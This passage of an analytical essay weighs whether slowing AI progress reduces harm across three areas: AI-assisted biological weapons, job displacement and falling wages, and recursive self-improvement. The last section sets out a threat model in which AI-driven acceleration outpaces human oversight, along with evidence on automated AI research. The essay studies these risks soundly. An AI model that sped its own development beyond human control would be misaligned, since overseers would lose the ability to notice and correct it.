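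AI companies also assess their own models against biological risk thresholds and add safeguards when a model reaches one. Amodei reports that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, around the top of the range Hong and colleagues estimated. Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 and several later models with stronger protections, including a filter for answers about biological weapons that makes up close to 5% of some models' running costs. Amodei worries that competitors could drop such filters to save money, since nothing requires companies to keep them.

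Amodei reports that by January 2026, Anthropic believed models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon. Such help mainly increases the number of people who could attack. If AI also helped experts design new weapons, those weapons might defeat vaccines and treatments that defenders have prepared.

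### Using the time before access spreads

The speed version of the argument concerns the time between the first AI model with a dangerous ability and the point when almost anyone can use one. Toner (2025) calls this period an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Although the best models keep getting more expensive to train, any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to match. An ability that needs a world-class computing cluster today is often available on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

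Keeping a given ability out of circulation permanently would therefore mean controlling ever smaller machines and ever more people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

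Toner would use the buffer to prepare society for the danger. She would also lengthen it by delaying the open release of new capabilities and by forecasting dangerous ones earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends that companies release models in stages to give society more time. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing how widely it has spread, and divides such measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes harmful use harder, which for pandemics would include checking DNA orders. Defence prevents the use from doing its initial harm, as cleaning indoor air would. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, as developing a vaccine quickly would.

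The value of a longer buffer depends on whether a defence will eventually arrive. Suppose again that the yearly risk is 1%, and that access spreads two years after the first capable model while effective defences arrive seven years after it. The world is then exposed for five years, with a 4.9% chance of catastrophe. One more year of buffer lowers this to 3.9%, about a fifth less. If no defence ever works, the extra year only delays a permanent exposure.

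In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect an AI-driven burst of technological progress to significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. This alone doesn't show that slower progress would be safer, because faster progress might also end the dangerous period sooner, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner found. The case for slowing down is stronger if defences take a fixed number of years to manufacture and build.

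In 2025, Toner thought the world had already entered the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens. She cited the system card for Deep Research, in which OpenAI wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with this. She also warned that a buffer could be too short, especially if several new threats arrived within a few years, which would overload the queue in the backlog model.

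### Defences that could change the end state

Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes a RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues that compares attackers and defenders in five respects. Attackers have the advantage in four. Pathogens spread faster than vaccines can reach people, and attacks are cheaper than defences. Attackers can also choose from more than 1,500 known human pathogens and keep trying after repeated failures. Defenders have better access to money, tools and knowledge, but cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode this advantage.

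According to Turner, making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response staff cost billions, with no end date. But defenders also have far more to lose. A 1% yearly chance of losing half of world output for ten years would mean an expected loss of 5% of a year's output, every year, before counting any deaths. That would easily justify spending billions on prevention. It may be harder to persuade governments to keep spending through decades in which nothing happens.

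Some defences work against many pathogens at once, so it matters less which one an attacker chooses. An outbreak grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. If that number is 3, masks and cleaner air can end the outbreak by preventing more than two-thirds of infections, but if it is 10, they have to prevent more than 90%. One way to clean air is *far-UVC*, a form of ultraviolet light intended to disinfect occupied rooms. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose installing it indoors but don't estimate the cost, while Amodei still describes it as a subject for research and development.

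Protective equipment already exists, but people need it before an outbreak reaches them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that without substantial preparations, such as stockpiled protective suits, a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense*, RAND researchers examine three catastrophic pandemic scenarios in which the United States would have to rely on physical protection because vaccines were not yet available.

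Early detection also helps because infections grow exponentially. If they double every five days, a warning fifty days earlier gives responders about a thousandth as many cases to deal with. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called on the United States to invest in AI-enabled disease surveillance and diagnostics, which suggests the Commission considers the present system inadequate.

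Companies that make custom DNA can screen each order for dangerous sequences. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends checks before DNA synthesis. However, Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu, and says that as of January 2026 the US had no federal screening requirement. Even if most providers screened orders, a determined buyer could look for one that didn't.

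Screening also works only while people buy DNA from companies instead of making their own. Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service, rather than letting anybody buy a machine. This would be much easier to arrange before thousands of laboratories own one. A RAND team has proposed something similar for data, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Only legitimate scientists would have access to the most easily misused datasets, though restrictions could slow research. Nobody can take back a dataset once people have copied it. For both measures, the order of events could determine how much danger remains in the long run, so this part of the argument is path-dependent.

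These defences can matter more than delay even if they are imperfect. If together they stopped nine out of ten would-be catastrophes, the yearly risk in the example would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the fifty-year risk from 39% to about 5%. But if AI also gave ten times as many people the ability to attack, and each was as likely to attack as before, the yearly risk would return to 1%.

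## Lost jobs and falling wages

People who say "AI will take our jobs" may be making either of two arguments. One is that machines will take over jobs faster than workers can find new ones. The other is that human labour will end up worth very little, because machines will do almost everything people can do, and more cheaply. Slower automation would ease the first problem but not necessarily the second.

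### How fast an occupation can shrink

People leave every occupation each year to retire, move away or change careers. Suppose 4% leave each year and employers replace none of them. After 17 years half the workers remain (0.96^17 ≈ 0.50), so the occupation has halved without any dismissals. If it halves in ten years instead, 66 of every 100 workers would remain without dismissals, so employers have to dismiss 16. If it halves in three years, they have to dismiss about 38, or about 40 if they spread the dismissals over the three years, since some of the people they dismiss early would have left anyway.

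Stretching the decline beyond 17 years gives no further protection to people already in the job, just as slowing arrivals further doesn't help once the backlog model's queue is gone. Even a 17-year decline closes the occupation to young people, who have to start elsewhere.

Individual firms can shrink faster than this. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Announcements like this one are weak evidence of how many workers AI has displaced across the economy. People who leave Block can work in the same occupation elsewhere unless other employers are cutting too, and executives may credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

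The speed argument about jobs depends on how fast employers adopt AI, and they may adopt it much more slowly than companies release new models. Rapid progress in AI laboratories is therefore not good evidence for the argument. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that AI could improve quickly at narrow tasks, such as those in AI research, without improving as quickly at the broader tasks that matter to the rest of the economy. Politics and regulation could also slow its use.

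### The case for gradual automation

Slower automation hurts some workers less, but everyone else waits longer for cheaper goods. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) weighs these effects by modeling the economy as a set of islands, each standing for a kind of job. A new technology arrives on some islands. Workers there can't earn more than it costs to do the same work by machine, so their wages fall as the technology gets cheaper. They gradually move to the other islands, where wages are rising. Everybody earns more in the long run, but some people spend many years stuck on islands where wages are falling.

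A temporary tax on the technology helps workers who are stuck in the jobs it automates. Suppose a worker earns $1.00 for a task and a machine can do it for 80 cents, which pushes the wage down to 80 cents. A 10% tax raises both the price of using the machine and the wage to 88 cents. The government also collects 8 cents each time a firm uses the machine. The best tax starts high, when many workers are stuck, and falls to zero as they leave.

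Lehr and Restrepo apply this to the automation of routine jobs in the United States after 1985. They estimate that the affected workers' incomes had fallen by 12% by 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. The best tax would have been 7.5–10% in the first decade, falling to about 1% by 2020 in the version that phases it out fastest. It would have eliminated these workers' overall welfare loss, estimated at 1–3%.

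However, they find no net benefit from slower technological progress itself. If the machine improved more slowly and still cost 88 cents, the wage would be the same as under the tax, but the extra 8 cents would pay for electricity and parts instead of going to the government. The answer to the slowing test is still yes, since displaced workers lose less when change is slower. But the test measures only the harm, and by this estimate the gain to displaced workers doesn't outweigh what everyone else gives up.

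*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2025) gives a reason to slow automation that doesn't depend on caring about inequality. Displaced workers expect their incomes to recover and would like to borrow until then, but banks won't lend them enough. They therefore lose income in the years when they need it most. Firms ignore this loss when they decide how quickly to automate, because they don't bear it. In principle, a slower pace combined with help for workers who change jobs could make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else.

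The best policy in Beraja and Zorzi's simulation slows automation so that it takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. They estimate that displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. A 2022 version of the paper put it at 4%, so the size of the benefit depends a lot on the details of the model. The government would have to give displaced workers an average of about $20,000 each in wage supplements to help them as much as this policy does.

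### What happened after Chinese imports surged

The best-studied recent example of rapid displacement is what economists call the *China shock*. Imports from China to the United States grew very quickly from the 1990s, and many American manufacturers could not compete. Lehr and Restrepo cite a study by David Autor and colleagues, which found that between 1992 and 2007 the average worker in an exposed industry lost half a year's earnings in total, compared with similar workers elsewhere.

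The losses lasted because few workers moved into unaffected work. Lehr and Restrepo infer that only 1.8% of the affected workers did so each year, compared with 2.7% for routine jobs. At that rate, half would still not have moved after 38 years, which is longer than most had left to work. A speed argument can therefore concern harm that lasts for the rest of a person's career. By the settling test this harm is temporary, but only because the affected workers eventually retire.

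Such slow movement also limits what a modest delay can do. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the shock reduced the affected workers' welfare by 9.5–12%, and that the best tax on Chinese imports, 5–10% through the 1990s, would still have left a loss of nearly 9%. Direct compensation did even less. A US programme for workers who lost their jobs to trade paid out less than one extra cent for every dollar of lost earnings, partly because officials found it hard to tell who had lost a job to imports. They would probably find it just as hard to tell who had lost a job to AI.

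In 1990 Colombia began cutting its tariffs, which fell by 37.5% in two years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that such a fast reform would have been right only if about 20% of workers in the protected industries could change jobs each year. The actual figure was about 3%.

These cases are weaker evidence about where jobs and wages eventually settle. Chinese imports affected a small part of the American workforce (1.6% by Lehr and Restrepo's count) while the rest of the economy kept hiring. If AI affects most occupations at once, displaced workers may have no better occupation to move to.

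### Damage that outlasts the transition

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) comes close to a formal version of the slowing test. In its model, the same share of tasks ends up automated whatever the pace. Displaced workers join a queue for retraining, and when the queue gets long and wages elsewhere are falling, some give up and leave the workforce for good. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and the number of workers displaced in the year of fastest adoption is proportional to the curve's speed parameter. If machines eventually replace 40% of the workforce, a speed of 0.2 displaces 2% of all workers in that year, and a speed of 0.6 displaces 6%.

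The argument is path-dependent, because two economies with identical machines end up with different numbers of people out of work if they adopted the machines at different speeds. Levy Yeyati's model has no younger generation to replace workers who give up, so in reality this difference would probably fade over several decades. Looking only at wages could also miss the damage, because fast adoption leaves fewer workers competing for jobs, and those who stay in work eventually earn more. Levy Yeyati concludes that the best pace of automation is slower than firms would choose, but that it rises with a country's capacity to retrain workers.

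Automating entry-level jobs could do damage that a slower pace would not prevent. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) considers careers in which people learn from junior work the skills that later make them productive seniors. If a machine is just good enough to be worth buying, it saves the firm little but lowers junior pay. Fewer people then choose careers that need long experience, and the economy later runs short of experienced workers. Total output ends up permanently lower than it was before the machine was introduced.

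Workers who are already senior gain, because experience becomes scarcer and they were juniors before junior pay fell. Later generations are worse off. This argument rests on where things settle, and the remedy may even be better machines, since Asriyan and colleagues find that automation raises both output and welfare if it is productive enough.

### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do everything people can do. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises exponentially, and only people can do the rest.

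Automation pushes wages in both directions. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of tasks that still need people, but it also crowds workers into fewer of those tasks. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, total wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than a machine, only while

K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

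If a unit of capital does as much as a worker in any task both can do, and machines can do 80% of tasks, the economy needs more than 4 units of capital per worker to keep labour scarce. It needs more than 19 if machines can do 95% of tasks, and more than 99 if they can do 99%. If investment doesn't keep up, the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

The outcome depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Suppose they don't, so that some work always remains for people, and that the share left to them shrinks by a rate r each year. The capital needed per worker then eventually grows at r too. If capital can grow at a faster rate s, workers stay scarce and wages keep rising, but if r is higher than s, wages collapse for good. Korinek and Suh's illustrative values put s at 18% a year, which gives the following results:

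| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 20% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for workers up to a rate of 9% a year, and increasingly bad for them beyond that. This turning point assumes that capital can grow by up to 18% a year. No large economy has sustained growth that fast, so the pattern matters more than the numbers. If capital could grow by only 4% a year, the turning point would be 2%, and wages would collapse if automation exceeded 4% a year.

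Suppose each tenfold improvement in machines halves the tasks left to people. If each improvement takes ten years, those tasks decrease by about 7% a year, and wages keep rising under the values in the table. If it takes three years, they decrease by about 23% a year and wages collapse. Machines end up able to do almost everything in both cases, but where wages settle depends on the pace, so this version of the argument is path-dependent.

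If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh think there could be such a maximum because the human brain has finite computing power. They simulate full automation in five years and in 20, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for reaching AGI. Wages collapse in both simulations, after about three years in the faster one. Slowing automation only changes when wages collapse, so this is an end-state argument.

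In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages again collapse within a few years, but they recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated. This is a speed argument, since investment could have kept up with slower automation. In the early years, workers could not tell from their wages whether the collapse was temporary or permanent.

Wages can collapse without reaching zero, and they can start rising again if AI also speeds up research, which makes both the machines and the people who do the same work more productive. Scarce land or minerals, however, can hold wages down. In a simulation where such resources earn 10% of income, labour stops being scarce after about 25 years, even though some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh don't model the two effects together, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

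A government could keep wages growing by holding automation back. In the 20-year scenario it would start in year 14 and could never stop, so it would be restricting automation permanently rather than delaying it. The economy would eventually give up almost all of its potential output. Workers might do much better if the government allowed automation and gave them part of the proceeds.

### Who owns the machines

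If most income comes from machines, its distribution depends on who owns them. Trammell and Patel observe in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that capital and labour have historically needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that can use the hammers would remove this limit. The share of income going to capital could then approach 100%, and inequality would depend almost entirely on wealth.

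Wealth is much less equal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American incomes at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and ownership of public shares at over 0.9. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would probably gain little value from automation. The rich also tend to save more and have access to better investments, so the wealth gap could keep growing.

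Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising share for capital is very different from a share of 100%. For labour's share to disappear, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep earning enough to attract new investment however much of it there is. Land or energy could run short, and rapid progress lowers the return on owning chips by making them obsolete sooner. Capital's share might stop at 60% or 70%. That would still be a large, permanent shift of income away from workers, so Albrecht's objection limits the end-state argument without refuting it.

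People might also keep paying for human work because a human does it, as at a concert. Trammell's follow-up for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), shows that even a mild preference of this kind could in theory keep labour's share high, because human work would stay scarce as robots multiplied. Trammell doubts this will happen, because beaches and land will stay scarce too, and going to a human concert takes time away from machine-made entertainment that may be far better. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up only 1.1% of American GDP.

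Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If output grows twentyfold while that share drops from 60% to 5%, total wages rise by two-thirds. Workers could then afford more than they do today but own almost none of the economy, which could affect their political influence.

### Temporary and lasting taxes

Research on robot taxes shows how the remedy depends on the kind of harm. According to Lehr and Restrepo, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that a government should tax robots during the transition, but the best tax falls to zero once the affected generations of workers have retired. The tax protects workers who chose their occupations too early to know about the robots. After they retire, it only makes production more expensive, because people who start their careers later can choose occupations with the robots in mind.

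This reasoning fails if no occupation will pay well. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* considers a government that sets policy purely for workers' benefit, as it might if they were the majority of voters. Such a government should tax capital more heavily than labour, even in the long run, and pay the difference to workers. Trammell and Patel also favour a steep tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances, but they think it would have to be global because owners can easily invest elsewhere. If owners put all their new investment in the lower-taxed of two countries, that country would have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, or after one year if it earns 100%.

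Timing matters for a tax on capital too. Albrecht warns that taxing capital hurts workers as long as production still needs them, because they earn more when they have more capital to work with. In Korinek and Suh's model, with automation at 15% a year and capital growing at 18%, wages rise by 6% a year, but a tax that cut capital's growth to 14% would make them collapse. While workers are still needed, a tax on automating new tasks is safer, provided it doesn't affect other investment. Waiting to tax capital until labour has lost its value avoids this harm to workers, but by then the owners of capital may be rich enough to block the tax.

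## AI systems that speed up their own development

The arguments about software, pandemics and jobs concern whether people can keep up with a given pace of AI progress. But AI systems now do part of the research that leads to better AI systems, so progress could speed up. In full *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems would build better AI systems, which would build better ones still, without human researchers. The fear is that events would then move too quickly for people to control.

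The time people would have to respond depends on the length of the *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff of a few months would leave time for little more than emergency decisions, while one of several decades would allow for elections, research and changes of mind.

### Losing control through speed

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* makes its case in four steps. AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. Faster change gives people less control, because they need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. Events could eventually move so fast that people play almost no part in them. A future that people have no part in choosing is likely to be bad for them. The page compares this to driving, where perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to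 react.

The first two steps are matters of degree, and mild versions of both are easy to accept. The third is a much stronger claim, since people can make hurried, bad decisions and still be the ones deciding. The fourth isn't about speed and needs a separate reason to expect bad results without human choices, such as AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones.

AI Impacts also lists the objection that civilization may have survived so far with little help from deliberate steering. If survival was mostly luck, people lose less when they can no longer steer. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is some evidence against the objection, because the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov had time to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

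"Speed" can mean four things in this argument. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace. Companies may develop new AI systems faster than engineers developed earlier technologies of similar importance. AI may produce other technologies, such as weapons, unusually quickly. Society may change unusually quickly as a result. A slower takeoff would reduce the last three but not the first, because a program that makes a thousand decisions a second does so even if its owners took thirty years to adopt it.

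### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

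If technology improves ten times faster, people still think at the same speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of technological progress at the normal pace in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

They think something like this could happen because the supply of research effort could grow so quickly. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model of given ability falls about tenfold each year while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. This growth makes little difference while AI does a small part of the work. But if AI effort matched the human total one year and then grew 25-fold, the combined total would be 13 times as large a year later.

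Technology would advance less than 13 times as fast, because the easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold rise in total research effort over that decade, or nearly a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger and AI doesn't create a self-sustaining feedback loop in its own development, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. This is far more than the 600-fold rise required, so their conclusion doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement.

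"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that AI will more likely than not produce a century of progress in a decade. This forecast depends on AI being able to do almost all the thinking involved in research, which the paper expects within two decades. It also depends on a guess about how much slow physical work, such as drug trials, would hold progress back. The paper allows for this by requiring ten times more research effort, and its conclusion stays the same. But an average can conceal large differences between fields. Mathematics and software could advance quickly while medicine lagged, which would be dangerous if new biological weapons were easier to design than vaccines were to test.

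### What people lose when events speed up

If AI systems speed up their own development, people may lose the chance to act on a *warning shot*, an accident or near miss that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 that if highly capable systems arrive soon after the first significant warning shots, the evidence from them will have less time to influence research and decisions.

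Assessing a warning takes time too. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered the models the company had in mid-July. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, almost four months after that mid-July cutoff. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

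The length of tasks that AI can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR devised the measure, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute software tasks in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks.

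Trial and error becomes harder for the same reason. Suppose a regulator tries out a safety rule and spends a year studying the results. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, the newest models at the end of that year can do tasks eight times as long as the models in the study could. The findings may still apply, but somebody has to check, which takes more time.

Laws take longer still. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a little over 39 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The table starts from 12-hour tasks and shows how far AI would advance during another 39 months of lawmaking. The last row uses the estimate in *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, that task length was growing tenfold a year.

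| Doubling time | Doublings in 39 months | Growth in task length | A 12-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.6 | 48-fold | Over 3 months of full-time work |
| 4 months | 9.8 | 860-fold | About 5 years of full-time work |
| 3.6 months | 10.8 | 1,800-fold | Almost 11 years of full-time work |

If the doubling time were four months, lawmakers would have to finish in about 22 months to face only the 5.6 doublings in the first row. The table is not a forecast. METR already struggles to measure tasks longer than about 16 hours, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Lawmakers can write rules that don't go out of date with every new model. Even so, the EU's negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through the process, after ChatGPT appeared.

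Monitoring would have to speed up too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted mainly by language models.

### When acceleration sustains itself

A technology can help to improve itself without setting off an explosion. Engineers use computers to design better computers, for example, but they have also needed ever more staff and money to keep up the pace. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model, it happens when

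return to research × research gain per point × points per efficiency gain > 1

The last two terms measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. *Algorithmic efficiency* is higher when training a model to a given score takes less computing power.

The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1. At that return, each time efficiency doubles, researchers need twice the effort to maintain the same percentage rate of improvement.

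The third term is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The outcome depends on the second term, which is how much each point adds to research effort. If each point adds about 15%, then 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is just enough to maintain the pace. If each point adds more than that, progress accelerates by itself. If each adds less, progress slows down unless companies keep adding people and chips.

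To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic staff reported producing about four times as much with Claude as without it. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and get about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort by only about 50%, when it would need to increase it by 100%. They consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, so the true average is probably below 9%.

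This is less reassuring than it looks, because the threshold is as uncertain as the observation. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to between 7% and 8%, below the observed 9%. But if effort has recently grown much faster than threefold, the threshold would be higher than 15%.

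An average also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, it would have averaged about 19% per point over those eight. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim this happened, but they think the effect of each point is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Forecasts for related events vary widely. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without human help.

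### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

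Having Claude rate Claude's contribution is a weakness, though the rise since February is hard to explain by bias alone if the method stayed the same. A 26% share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

Claude is much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, and asked its models to suggest one instead. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better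 only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI has published less. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI finds the tools worth the computing power, but the share may have started near zero. In December 2025, OpenAI said that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

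The best evidence about overall speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate for models from all developers was 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic.

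If so, progress without that contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI has made it about 1.7 times faster than that. This is consistent with the August Risk Report, where Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

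A faster pace alone is not evidence of a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, before coding agents were widely used. It roughly coincided with the rise of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies had found a better way to train models, and such discoveries can speed up progress for a while without AI doing any of the research.

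### Bottlenecks in computing and data

AI researchers need chips as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A laboratory that can test only ten ideas a month gains little from an AI model that proposes a thousand, unless the model is also good at picking the best ten. Some improved algorithms work well only in very large training runs, so a laboratory may have to wait for more chips before it can benefit from them.

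A shortage of data could also be a limit, since some improvements that look like better algorithms may come from better training data. Filtering out poor text seems to help only once. However, AI may be able to create new practice problems for later stages of training, which could ease this limit.

Progress may also stall after a spurt if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half the computing power. If AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one part but can't improve the other, the whole run becomes only about twice as efficient. Anthropic has already run into a similar limit with human work, when Claude was writing most of the code and the people reviewing it became the bottleneck.

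Researchers disagree about how tight these limits are. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making researchers work about five times faster would double overall progress. The same post quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one Anthropic had observed. METR later found that progress had roughly doubled, which fits Redwood's guess better, though not all of that acceleration came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration.

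These bottlenecks make endless acceleration unlikely, but the speed argument doesn't depend on it. A three-year spurt could end before a law like the AI Act takes effect. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

### Continuous progress can still be fast

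Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI would probably transform the world gradually, because people will already be using a slightly less capable system before anyone builds an extremely capable one. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

This is a good reply to the fear of a sudden jump from harmless to overwhelming AI. Weaker systems would provide warnings and help with safety research, and no single project would be likely to get far ahead of all the others. But Christiano's takeoff is slow only compared with a sudden jump. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes over twenty years to double. A law that takes 39 months to pass would take up most of those four years.

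Gradual change might even make warnings easier to ignore. People who have watched ten models improve without disaster may pay less attention to the eleventh, and each small step can look safe when it is compared only with the one before.

### Using AI to respond faster

AI can also help people notice and deal with dangers. AI Impacts lists this among the main counterarguments, and it is a strong one, because faster progress doesn't overload defenders who speed up just as much.

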